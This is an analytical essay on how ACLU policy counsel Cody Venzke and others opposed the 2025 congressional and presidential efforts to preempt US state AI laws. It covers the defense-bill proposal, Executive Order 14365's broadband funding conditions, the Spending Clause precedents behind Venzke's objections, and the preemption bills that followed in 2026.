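# Cody Venzke on the late-2025 attempts to override state AI laws: the defense bill and the Trump executive order

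## Cody Venzke, the ACLU and the first attempts to block state AI laws

In November and December 2025, Republican leaders in Congress and President Donald Trump tried to override U.S. state laws on artificial intelligence. The congressional leaders wanted to add a block on such laws to the annual defense bill, and Trump signed an executive order against them on December 11. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organization that lobbies and litigates, opposed both. Cody Venzke, a lawyer who was then the ACLU's senior policy counsel for surveillance, privacy and technology, was one of the people who spoke for it.

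Earlier in 2025, before the defense bill and the executive order, Congress considered a ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1, and three weeks later the White House took up the idea again in a policy plan. Venzke wrote more fully about the subject in June and July, during that earlier round, than in November and December, when his public remarks were few and short.

### Venzke's work at the ACLU

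In 2025 Venzke worked in the ACLU's National Political Advocacy Department in Washington. According to his ACLU biography, he focused mainly on privacy law for consumers and children, on safe and non-discriminatory AI, and on how public bodies use data. He joined the ACLU from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, where he worked on student privacy. He is also an author of a legal treatise on education data. Earlier in his career he was a lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone service, radio signals and cable television. That experience is relevant to the dispute because the White House twice tried to use the FCC against state AI laws.

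The ACLU's *Senior Policy Counsel for Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Technology* (2026), an advertisement for what looks like the same post, gives a fairly clear idea of what Venzke's job involved. The holder leads the organization's federal policy work on AI, drafts bills, lobbies members of Congress and executive officials, and comments to the press. Venzke's letters and press statements are therefore advocacy, written to influence votes or to fit into a news story, and they compress legal claims that he set out more carefully elsewhere.

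He no longer holds the post. A copy of an ACLU page from April 2026 lists him as "Former Senior Policy Counsel". The advertisement is dated March 30, 2026, and the ACLU's *News & Commentary written by Jina John* shows that John, previously at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, now covers AI, privacy and technology as senior policy counsel. Venzke seems to have stayed with the ACLU, because the Privacy + Security Forum, a conference held in Washington on November 4–6, 2026, listed him among its speakers as a senior staff attorney in the ACLU's Speech, Privacy & Technology Project. He most likely moved from the ACLU's lobbying side to its legal staff by the spring of 2026, but the speaker list is the only evidence for the new job, and the date of the change is unknown.

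### What preemption is

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which federal law prevails where the two conflict. Congress preempts state laws by passing a statute, which sometimes names the laws it displaces. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services". In other cases, courts infer preemption from a federal scheme so thorough that it leaves no room for state laws, which lawyers call field preemption. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, gives nuclear power as an example. Courts read the Atomic Energy Act as displacing state laws on the construction and operation of nuclear plants, but many other state laws about those plants survived.

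A president has no general power to override state law. An executive order directs the executive branch, and any authority to do more must come from a statute or the Constitution. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1952, when it ruled against President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills. Similarly, agencies such as the FCC can override state law only within the powers Congress has given them.

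Congress can also give states a reason to drop their own laws by attaching conditions to federal grants, within limits that courts derive from the Spending Clause. Strictly speaking, this is not preemption, because a state's law stays valid if the state turns down the money. Venzke and the ACLU use the word for both direct overrides and grant conditions, and much of the 2025 dispute was about grant conditions.

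### The state laws at stake

The best-known target was the Colorado AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. He did so despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that favors such laws. The act covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those used in important decisions about people's jobs, health care, education or housing. It gave companies a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, roughly meaning unlawful disadvantage to people on grounds such as race or sex that results from the use of an automated system. A lender, for example, had to take steps to prevent its software from turning down applicants of one race at a higher rate, rather than wait for a lawsuit.

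In late 2025 the act had passed but was not yet in force. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, it was originally due to take effect in February 2026, but the state later delayed it to June 30, 2026.

California had two further examples. SB 53, a September 2025 law, requires developers of frontier models (the most capable AI systems) to publish information about how they handle safety, and protects employees who report dangers. It was to take effect in January 2026. The state had also finished its regulations on automated decision-making under its consumer privacy act. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) writes in *A view from DC*, a column for an association of privacy professionals, that these rules give substance to what had been little more than a placeholder in the privacy law. Companies have until January 1, 2027 to comply.

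None of these three sets of rules was binding yet when the fight over the defense bill began, which slightly weakens the case on both sides. Supporters of preemption warned that state laws would hold back innovation. Bullock considers that worry legitimate but called it speculative, because the AI laws then in effect placed no significant burden on developers. Opponents warned of lost protections, but some of those protections had not yet taken effect.

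Colorado's AI law never took effect in its original form. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine analyzed in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law gives consumers certain rights and requires transparency and documentation when an automated tool "materially influence[s]" a consequential decision about them. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, though a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was pending when Polis signed it and could have delayed that date.

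The retreat had other causes besides Washington. Polis had doubts about the first law from the day he signed it, legislators tried and failed to amend it in 2025, and industry complained throughout. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored the replacement, told CBS News in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) that the earlier law was "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been ahead of his time.

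Even the narrower law is still in dispute. The state attorney general's office has told companies that it will focus first on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) replied in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a promise is not binding, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked the state for stronger rules.

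### The moratorium in the budget bill

The first federal attempt to stop laws of this kind came in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium as part of a large budget bill. The moratorium would have barred states and municipalities from enforcing almost any law or regulation aimed at AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget legislation by a simple majority, whereas an ordinary bill would have needed about seven Democratic votes to overcome a filibuster.

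The proposal changed several times in the Senate. Bullock recounts that its supporters renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it from ten years to five, and exempted "generally applicable" laws, meaning those that apply to AI only as they apply to any other technology. They also tied it to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal program that pays for internet access in places without good service. Senate rules limit reconciliation bills to budgetary matters, and a condition on grant money fit that limit better than a flat ban.

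On June 30, the day before the Senate voted, Venzke (2025) wrote to senators on the ACLU's behalf. He asked them to support an amendment by the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Edward Markey that would strike the moratorium, and warned that the ACLU would count the vote in its published ratings of members of Congress. He argued that the moratorium would undermine existing state protections against AI uses that lead to discrimination in housing, credit, education and employment, and would stop states from dealing with newer problems around data centers, generative AI, deepfakes and chatbots. The ACLU also opposed the budget bill as a whole.

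The second group is the stronger part of the argument. A state that wants to regulate chatbots specifically has to pass a law that singles them out, and the moratorium covered such laws. Its effect on discrimination protections was more mixed. The exemption for generally applicable laws would probably have saved an ordinary ban on housing discrimination, whether or not a landlord used software, but it would not have Colorado's law or others like it, which impose duties specific to AI. Colorado's law was an "existing" protection only in the sense that it had been enacted, because it had not yet taken effect.

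Venzke gave most space to the politics. Republican governors of 17 states had written to the Senate against the moratorium, and he named every state. He quoted their request to "let states function as the laboratories of democracy", an old phrase for the idea that states try out policies from which the rest of the country can learn. The ACLU could use the list to show Republican senators that opposition to the moratorium was not a liberal cause. Venzke added that the states' work would serve as a foundation for "eventual federal legislation". He objected to Congress removing state laws before it had anything to replace them with, and did not argue that AI should be left to the states permanently.

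One reply to that complaint is that Congress has sometimes preempted state law so that nobody would regulate, and the Airline Deregulation Act is the standard example. Bullock accepts the precedent but still opposes the moratorium because it was too broad. The 1978 act displaced state rules on fares, routes and services but left alone state law on pilot licensing, airport zoning and damaged luggage. An equivalent of the moratorium would have overridden every state law about airplanes, at a time when few people knew what an airport would look like. On this view, the missing federal standard is a serious defect mainly because the ban was so broad.

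The link to BEAD was perhaps what worried Venzke most. He wrote that it left states in an "untenable position" because they had to choose between regulating AI and expanding broadband to communities that had little or none. Venzke referred to state funding under the program in general, while Bullock describes the condition as applying to new BEAD funding. If so, the choice would have been less difficult, since a state could have kept both its AI laws and its earlier grant by declining the new money. In either case, states with the most unserved rural areas would have felt the most pressure, and several of them, including Alaska and Montana, had governors on Venzke's list.

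On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Venzke and other critics of preemption have cited the figure ever since. It shows that almost no senator was willing to defend this version in a recorded vote, but it is weaker evidence about preemption in general. Even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, voted to strike it. Bullock wrote in November that many Republicans and one or two influential Democrats still wanted some kind of federal preemption, and concluded that any new moratorium would need to come with a substantive federal policy to have a realistic chance.

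### The AI Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, the White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". Two of its proposals concerned state AI laws, and Venzke (2025) described them a week later in *Trump AI Action Plan Raises Legal Questions, Potentially Violates Constitution*. The first was that federal agencies would "consider a state's AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related funding, and limit the funding if the state's rules might hinder its effectiveness. The second was that the FCC would evaluate whether state AI regulations interfered with its work under the Communications Act of 1934. The White House added that the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass prudent laws that do not unduly restrict innovation.

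Venzke responded the same day in an ACLU press statement. He said Congress had "overwhelmingly rejected this approach" and "now the administration is moving forward unilaterally." He again cited the 99–1 vote and the 17 governors. He also objected to two parts of the plan unrelated to the states. One would remove references to diversity, misinformation and climate from the federal AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies that build or use AI. The other would require federal contractors to supply AI systems "free from top-down ideological bias", which he thought might lead to censorship of what AI can say about race or gender.

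The charge of acting alone is fair as a description of the politics, because the administration was pursuing much the same end without Congress after Congress had dropped a measure. But Venzke overstated the likeness when he wrote in his essay that the White House had decided to do "exactly what the Senate had just rejected". The moratorium was a proposed statute that would have barred enforcement of nearly all state AI laws. In the plan, the administration asked agencies to consider those laws when awarding certain funds, and asked the FCC to study them. The governors' letter was also about the moratorium, so it doesn't show what they thought of the plan.

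The press statement was also more bluntly worded than the plan. Venzke spoke of "cutting off" AI-related money to states with robust protections and of the FCC "potentially" overriding their laws. In the essay, he addressed the objection that few federal funds count as AI-related and that only laws that hinder a funded program would matter. "Admittedly, that is what the plan says," he wrote, but he considered the key terms malleable. He argued that an administration could treat school technology, rural broadband or local cybersecurity grants as AI-related, and could decide that a privacy law, or a zoning rule that slows data center construction, hinders AI. He noted that the administration had already withdrawn or threatened funds in disputes with New York over immigration and with universities over student protests.

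This was a prediction about how officials would use vague language, and nobody could test it in July 2025. Venzke noted that the plan was not a legal document and had no effect of its own, and that the administration would need an executive order and action by the agencies to carry it out.

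## The attempt to add preemption to the defense bill

Supporters of preemption next turned to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets U.S. defense policy. Congress treats the bill as must-pass, so members often attach unrelated measures to it. On November 17, 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, a Louisiana Republican, told Punchbowl News that the House was "looking at" adding a block on state AI laws. *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reported that congressional leaders hoped to settle the defense bill before Thanksgiving and hold the final votes in early December.

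### Scalise's proposal and its withdrawal

Both chambers had already passed versions of the defense bill without preemption, as MacKenzie noted in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*. MacKenzie was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that campaigned against the proposal. Trump endorsed the idea on November 18, writing on his social media site, "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill." House Republican leaders wanted the measure in the bill at Trump's request, according to *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025).

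Nobody published the text of the proposal, so outsiders could not tell how long it would block state AI laws, which laws it would cover, or whether it would again depend on broadband grants. These details mattered because the parties had disagreed about the summer moratorium even when they could read its text. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025), that moratorium would have offered $500 million in new BEAD money only to states that did not regulate AI companies heavily. Democrats argued that it would also have let the Commerce Department take back some of the program's existing money. On December 1, the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said the defense bill proposal "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet" (S&P Global, 2025).

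The main obstacle was the Senate, where the measure would need 60 votes this time. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called the provision "a poison pill" and promised to block it. In a November 20 letter, Senators Markey and Warren urged Senate Democrats to vote against the whole defense bill because of this and other provisions they expected it to contain (Senator Markey's office, 2025).

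On December 2 Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption but that supporters were "still looking at other places", according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Everett had reported a day earlier that congressional leaders would not let the AI dispute block the bill, and that Trump might turn to executive action if they left preemption out. Trump signed his order on December 11.

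### The letters against it

More than 250 organizations signed a letter to congressional leaders dated November 19. MLex's *Over 250 organizations urge Congress to oppose a ban* (2025) names the advocacy group Demand Progress as the organizer. The signers included unions, parents' groups, civil-rights organizations, EPIC and Venzke's former employer, the Center for Democracy & Technology, but not the ACLU. Neither the ACLU nor Venzke seems to have published a letter or statement about the defense bill while the proposal was under consideration, although they may have lobbied on it privately. The coalition's arguments overlap with Venzke's but can't be attributed to him.

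Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025) says that preemption would leave a company "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public" even if it deliberately designed a harmful algorithm. The signatories could not have known this because they had no text of the proposal, and the last version of the summer moratorium had exempted generally applicable laws. Their better argument was that such laws are hard to enforce without transparency. For example, a state might keep its power to sue a landlord for racial discrimination, but its lawyers would first need to learn how the landlord's software ranked applicants. A law requiring companies to disclose this is aimed specifically at automated systems, so it is the kind of law a moratorium would block.

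State officials worried more about how quickly they could act. In a bipartisan letter asking Congress to "not inject an AI moratorium" into the defense bill, attorneys general warned that preemption could stop states from reacting quickly to new risks. They listed scams, chatbots that feed users' delusions and AI tools that engage children inappropriately, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation*. Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back Again Against Proposed State Law AI Ban* counts 36 signatories, slightly fewer than the 40 who signed a similar letter in May. More than 280 state lawmakers, some of them Republicans, also objected, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology.

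The California Attorney General wrote separately that any federal AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that Congress should set minimum protections and let states add to them. This position is narrower than opposing all federal AI law, and it became important in 2026.

### Venzke's case and the case for one national rule

Venzke made his policy case in remarks about the summer moratorium, the AI Action Plan and Trump's order, and most of it applies to Congress as much as to the president. In June he complained that Congress would remove state protections before it had anything to replace them with. In the ACLU's July statement he asked for robust safeguards from both "states and the federal government". In December, in a statement quoted by Government Technology, he accused Trump of "displacing states from their critical role" in making AI safe, trustworthy and nondiscriminatory.

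Trump and other supporters of preemption often describe AI as a race with China. Venzke also argued that a country will not win such a race if its own people cannot trust its AI. He made this argument to WIRED in November, after a draft of Trump's order leaked. Security Management's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order, Attempting to Penalize States’ Regulatory Efforts* presented it alongside Trump's.

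Venzke did not explain how weaker rules would slow adoption, but presumably people and businesses would hold back from AI systems they distrust. The coalition made a similar argument in its letter, comparing AI to the automobile, which it said spread partly because of protections against harm. It also cited a poll in which 80 percent of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI and data security. The poll shows that the rules were popular, but not that people would use AI less without them, and Venzke offered no evidence on that point in these short remarks.

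Supporters of a national rule began with the argument that complying with many different state laws is costly. Trump said of AI investment that "you can forget it" if companies "had to get 50 different approvals from 50 different states" (Fine Day Radio, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Block State AI Regulations*). A company that sells the same product nationwide has to check each state's definitions, deadlines and paperwork, and may end up following the strictest rule everywhere. The burden is heaviest for small firms, because a large company can spread its legal costs over more customers. Trump used this argument when he signed his order, but *Trump’s AI executive order promises ‘one rulebook’* (Bellan, 2025) reports that startups and legal experts feared the order would prolong the uncertainty through court battles.

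Trump exaggerated the burden as it stood in 2025. Neither Colorado's act nor California's SB 53 required a company to get the state's approval before selling an AI system, and the same wire story lists only Colorado, California, Utah and Texas as having laws that set some broad rules for AI. Still, the number of state laws was growing fast. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing House Democrats, reported that 38 states had adopted around 100 AI measures that year. The caucus, which had voted by a supermajority to oppose preemption in the defense bill, cited this figure as proof that states were protecting people, but the figure also supports the complaint about a patchwork.

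It is harder to say how much the differences between these laws cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated that a ten-year pause on state AI rules would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. S&P Global explains that the savings would come from cheaper government purchasing and from taxes on an AI-driven productivity boom. The estimate depends on the size of that boom and how much state laws would reduce it, and it does not measure what companies spend on compliance. Later evidence suggests that state laws sometimes overlap. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favors free markets, describes all three as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Companies may still face three versions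 of each requirement, but they can use much of the same preparation for all three.

The best reply to Venzke is that his argument from trust supports regulation in general, but not state regulation in particular. A good federal law could also build trust, and it would protect people in the 12 states that adopted no AI measure in 2025. Some opponents of the defense-bill proposal accepted part of this. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, told S&P Global that the group shared the desire for a unified standard and that Congress should enact one.

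Venzke's side could answer that nobody was offering such a law. Lima-Strong pointed out that no federal AI standard existed or seemed close, whereas in the debate over data privacy, members of both parties had wanted a federal standard to replace state laws. In November 2025 the practical choice was between state rules and, for many uses of AI, no specific rules. Given that choice, Venzke's argument is the stronger one, though it weakens as Congress offers more in exchange for preemption.

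### Congress's power and the two "rejections"

Venzke's constitutional objections to Trump's actions have little force against a statute. In July he complained that the president was "acting beyond any statute passed by Congress", but preemption in the defense bill would have been a statute passed by Congress. Congress "undoubtedly" has the authority to preempt some state AI laws, according to a commentary from LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI. A condition on grant money might have raised Spending Clause problems, depending on its wording, but a direct override of state laws on commercial AI would have had a firm constitutional basis. The dispute was therefore mostly about whether preemption was wise and whether the defense bill was a proper way to enact it.

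Critics objected that preemption was a late addition to a bill that members could hardly vote against. Congress has used the defense bill for wider purposes before. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) mentions the 2019 act, which effectively banned the government from using equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. It also counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act that Congress passed without preemption in December 2025. Most of the provisions it analyzes concern the military's own use of AI, which is much closer to the bill's subject than a state rule on hiring software. The more serious procedural complaint was that neither chamber had considered the measure and the public could not read it. For some opponents, though, procedure was secondary. EFF, a digital-rights group, said its concerns would remain if supporters moved the proposal to a standalone bill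 or an executive order.

In his December statement, Venzke called preemption a policy that "the Republican-led Congress has rejected not once, but twice". The first rejection was the Senate's 99–1 vote against a moratorium that the House had passed, and the second was Scalise's announcement. Members never voted on preemption in the defense bill, and Scalise said there was "still an interest" in it.

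"Rejected" is a defensible word for both attempts if it means that supporters tried and failed to get preemption through Congress. They needed 60 votes in the Senate, faced open opposition from Democrats and some Republicans, and gave up. MacKenzie, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, credits a broad public backlash, though ARI had helped organize the opposition and had an interest in that explanation. But the leaders' decision to leave preemption out of the bill doesn't show how many members opposed it, and members had no text to oppose. In a June 2026 press release, the ACLU made the stronger and less accurate claim that Congress had "twice overwhelmingly rejected" such proposals, when only the first rejection had a vote count that could support "overwhelmingly."

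### Preemption in Congress in 2026

That press release was a response to a new kind of proposal. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, but not laws on the use or deployment of AI.

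In exchange, the draft contained federal rules. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk", which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. A document from Trahan's office listed some of the state laws that would be preempted, including a California law that requires developers to post summaries of their training data. It said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the federal standards.

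Jina John, who by then covered AI policy for the ACLU, replied that the draft "fails to learn from Congress's previous attempts". She said the federal government must not give technology companies "a blank check to deploy these technologies" without state oversight. This criticism applies more to the 2025 moratorium than to the draft, which expressly preserved state laws on deployment. The ACLU's claim that states could no longer place privacy, antidiscrimination or safety duties on developers was better founded. For instance, a state could still have penalized an employer for using a biased hiring model, but it might not have been able to make the developer test the model for bias before selling it.

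The draft addressed part of Venzke's earlier complaint, since it would have replaced some of the state laws it removed with federal rules. Critics then questioned whether those rules made up for the loss of the state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group that had signed the coalition letter, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it protected less than it preempted.

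In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarized a Reuters report that Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate bill to override state AI laws. The bill would also require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the government block unsafe releases, subject to challenge in federal court. The senators had not published the text by mid-September. In the House, 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

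There is little sign that supporters tried again to add preemption to the defense bill. In July 2026, Basumallik and colleagues wrote that the AI provisions in the committee versions of the next defense bill dealt with autonomous weapons, procurement and adversaries' capabilities. That is weak evidence about the final bill, because Scalise made his 2025 attempt after both chambers had passed their versions.

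By December 2026 the leading bills had moved toward the critics' position. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious proposals on frontier AI: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would let the federal government block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws. Trahan had introduced the first version of her bill in July as H.R. 9925, which *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes as a possible first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI. Within six months she had gone from co-writing a three-year preemption to sponsoring a bill without that kind of override. The Obernolte-Trahan draft and the Senate negotiators' plan were the proposals known to override state laws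 more broadly, and Congress had enacted neither.

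## The executive order's conditions on federal funding

Nine days after Scalise dropped preemption from the defense bill, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The official text, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), sets a U.S. policy of keeping the country dominant in AI through "a minimally burdensome national policy framework". Trump asked his advisers to draft a recommendation to Congress for such a framework. In the meantime, he told federal agencies to act against the "most onerous and excessive" state laws.

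Trump could not cancel state laws by executive order, so he relied on lawsuits, agency proceedings and conditions on federal funding. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, considered the funding conditions the most likely of these to affect state legislation.

### From the November draft to the signed order

The full draft, dated November 19, first appeared in Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. The draft accused California of passing a burdensome disclosure law based on mere speculation, and blamed state AI laws on people who spread fear to shape regulation to their advantage. Trump dropped both passages from the final order, leaving Colorado's AI Act as the only state law he named. He added that a national framework should protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyrights and safeguard communities.

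The funding section hardly changed between the draft and the signed order. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States* (2025) describes the final order as milder in language but with the same restriction on broadband money. Under the draft, a state could lose money over any law that the Commerce Department identified as conflicting with federal AI policy. The signed order also requires the law to be "onerous", a potentially important addition that Trump did not define.

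Commerce had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of onerous laws. The list had to include at least those that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and those that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The first category fits Trump's complaint about Colorado. For example, a lender's model might predict defaults accurately but reject applicants of one race more often. Colorado might have treated that gap as evidence of discrimination, but if the lender adjusted the model to narrow it, the administration could call the new predictions less truthful.

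The order has exceptions for state laws on child safety, computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), state governments' own purchase and use of AI, and "other topics as shall be determined". These exceptions apply only to section 8, the recommendation to Congress. Trump's advisers may not propose that Congress preempt such laws, but the text does not stop Commerce from listing one as onerous or denying the state money because of it. The White House said separately that it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), but the administration could change that policy without amending the order.

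### What the order does with the money

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department's broadband agency, divided BEAD's $42.45 billion among 56 states and territories in June 2023. Two years later, NTIA's *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025) rewrote the program's rules. It promised taxpayers the "Benefit of the Bargain", which in practice meant favoring the cheapest way to connect each home instead of favoring fiber-optic cable. NTIA also withdrew its approval of states' plans to spend the money on anything besides building networks. As a result, roughly $21 billion, about half of the total, was left over.

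In Section 5(a) of the December order, Trump told Commerce to issue a policy notice, again within 90 days, that makes states with onerous AI laws ineligible for these remaining non-deployment funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The threat was much larger than the one in the summer moratorium, because a state could no longer protect its BEAD money by declining new funds. Bullock notes that it was also not supported by any new statute.

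Section 5(b) covers other discretionary grants, which agencies have some freedom to award or refuse, unlike mandatory programs such as Medicaid. By Bullock's figures, the federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it in discretionary grants. Trump asked for less here, requiring agencies only to review their programs and determine whether they "may condition" grants on a state not enacting an AI law that conflicts with federal policy. A state that already has such a law could still qualify if it signed a binding agreement not to enforce the law during the grant's performance period. The law would stay on the books, but under a three-year grant the state could not enforce it for three years.

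The condition could also cover any law that the Justice Department challenges under the order. Read literally, it could make a state ineligible for a grant because of a lawsuit that the state goes on to win.

The ACLU said in its December 11 statement that under these instructions agencies must "withhold" funds. That is nearly right for BEAD's non-deployment funds, although Commerce may go only as far as the law allows. It overstates the instructions on other grants, because an agency that reviewed its programs and found it had no power to add an AI condition would have done what Trump asked.

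In July, Venzke predicted that officials might treat broadband money as AI-related, and Trump did so with BEAD. The order is also vague in the way that led Venzke to call the AI Action Plan "ripe for political abuse". States can't tell in advance which laws will count as onerous, and Commerce has to consult four White House advisers when it decides. This vagueness makes abuse possible, but to show that abuse happened, Venzke would need a case in which the administration punished one state for a law it tolerated in another.

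### Venzke's constitutional argument

After the draft order leaked in November, Venzke objected that a president acting alone cannot put conditions on federal funds. On December 11 he called the order unconstitutional. He said the Supreme Court had made clear that a president "may not unilaterally and retroactively change the conditions on federal grants to states" (Northey and Clark, 2025, *Trump goes to war with states over AI*). He had explained this reasoning in July, in his essay on the AI Action Plan and in an interview for Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plan Thwarting State AI Laws to Spur Preemption Fights* (2025).

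Congress has the power to decide how the government spends money and to attach conditions. A state that takes the money accepts the conditions, and Venzke told Bloomberg Government that a grant therefore acts as "a sort of contract". For the contract to be fair, he said, "you have to know what the terms of the deal are". A state therefore needs clear notice of the conditions when it receives the money, and the government can't add new ones afterward. In the essay, Venzke added that a condition must relate to the purpose of the grant. He concluded that an AI condition would probably fail both requirements if agencies imposed it on existing money for schools, broadband or cybersecurity.

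Venzke named no cases, but his wording on clear notice comes from *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981). A resident of a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities had sued over living conditions there, relying on a "bill of rights" in a federal grant statute. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not told states clearly enough that they would have to honor those rights if they took the money. It compared such statutes to contracts and said Congress may not surprise states with "retroactive" conditions.

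The requirement that a condition relate to the grant's purpose comes from *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had told the Transportation Department to withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Supreme Court upheld the law because a higher drinking age would make highways safer. The Court has never struck down a grant condition for being unrelated to the grant's purpose, so this part of Venzke's argument has less support in the case law than the part about notice.

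*NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) added a limit on how Congress can use funding to pressure states. Under the Affordable Care Act, states that refused to expand Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, could lose all their existing Medicaid money, which could exceed 10 percent of a state's budget. The Supreme Court ruled that this was coercion. Congress could offer new money on new terms, but it could not threaten to withhold existing money from states that refused those terms.

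These three cases limit Congress, but the president faces a further limit. Because Congress controls spending, an agency can add a condition to a grant only if a statute allows it. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this rule to an order from Trump's first term against "sanctuary" cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. The court ruled that Trump could not withhold their grants without authorization from Congress. A state could therefore defeat an AI condition even if Congress could have imposed the same one.

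Venzke's December statement combines the two kinds of limit. *Pennhurst* supports his word "retroactively", while "unilaterally" depends on the separation of powers between Congress and the president. None of the three Supreme Court cases involved a president adding a condition without Congress. Venzke was probably right about the law, but he credited the Supreme Court with a rule that lower courts have done more to apply to grants.

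The most similar recent case concerned the Transportation Department, which followed another Trump order in 2025 by requiring recipients, in all its grant agreements, to cooperate with immigration enforcement. Bullock reports that the federal district court in Rhode Island ruled against this condition in early November on three grounds: the department had exceeded its authority under the grant statutes, acted arbitrarily under the Administrative Procedure Act (the law on how agencies make decisions), and violated the Spending Clause. Bullock thought states could plausibly make all three arguments about BEAD. He did not predict that they would win, because a higher court might reverse the Rhode Island ruling and the two programs differ.

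### California's broadband money

The strength of Venzke's objection depends on whether a state has already accepted the money, is waiting for it, or is applying for something new. California would be an obvious candidate for Commerce's list because it has enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). NTIA allocated the state about $1.86 billion of BEAD money in 2023. In November 2026 California accepted $1.4 billion of it to build networks, leaving roughly $460 million of the allocation (Neenan, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*, 2026).

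The $1.4 billion is the safest part. Section 5(a) does not affect it, because that section makes states ineligible only for non-deployment funds. If Commerce added an AI condition now, it would be changing the deal after California accepted it, and Venzke's objection would be strongest. The state had less protection before it accepted. Consumer advocates urged it to refuse because they feared the administration's conditions would effectively nullify California's net neutrality law, which bars internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic. California took the money and said it still wanted to enforce its rules. That dispute is not about AI, but it shows how an agency can press a state to change its laws by setting conditions before the state accepts the money.

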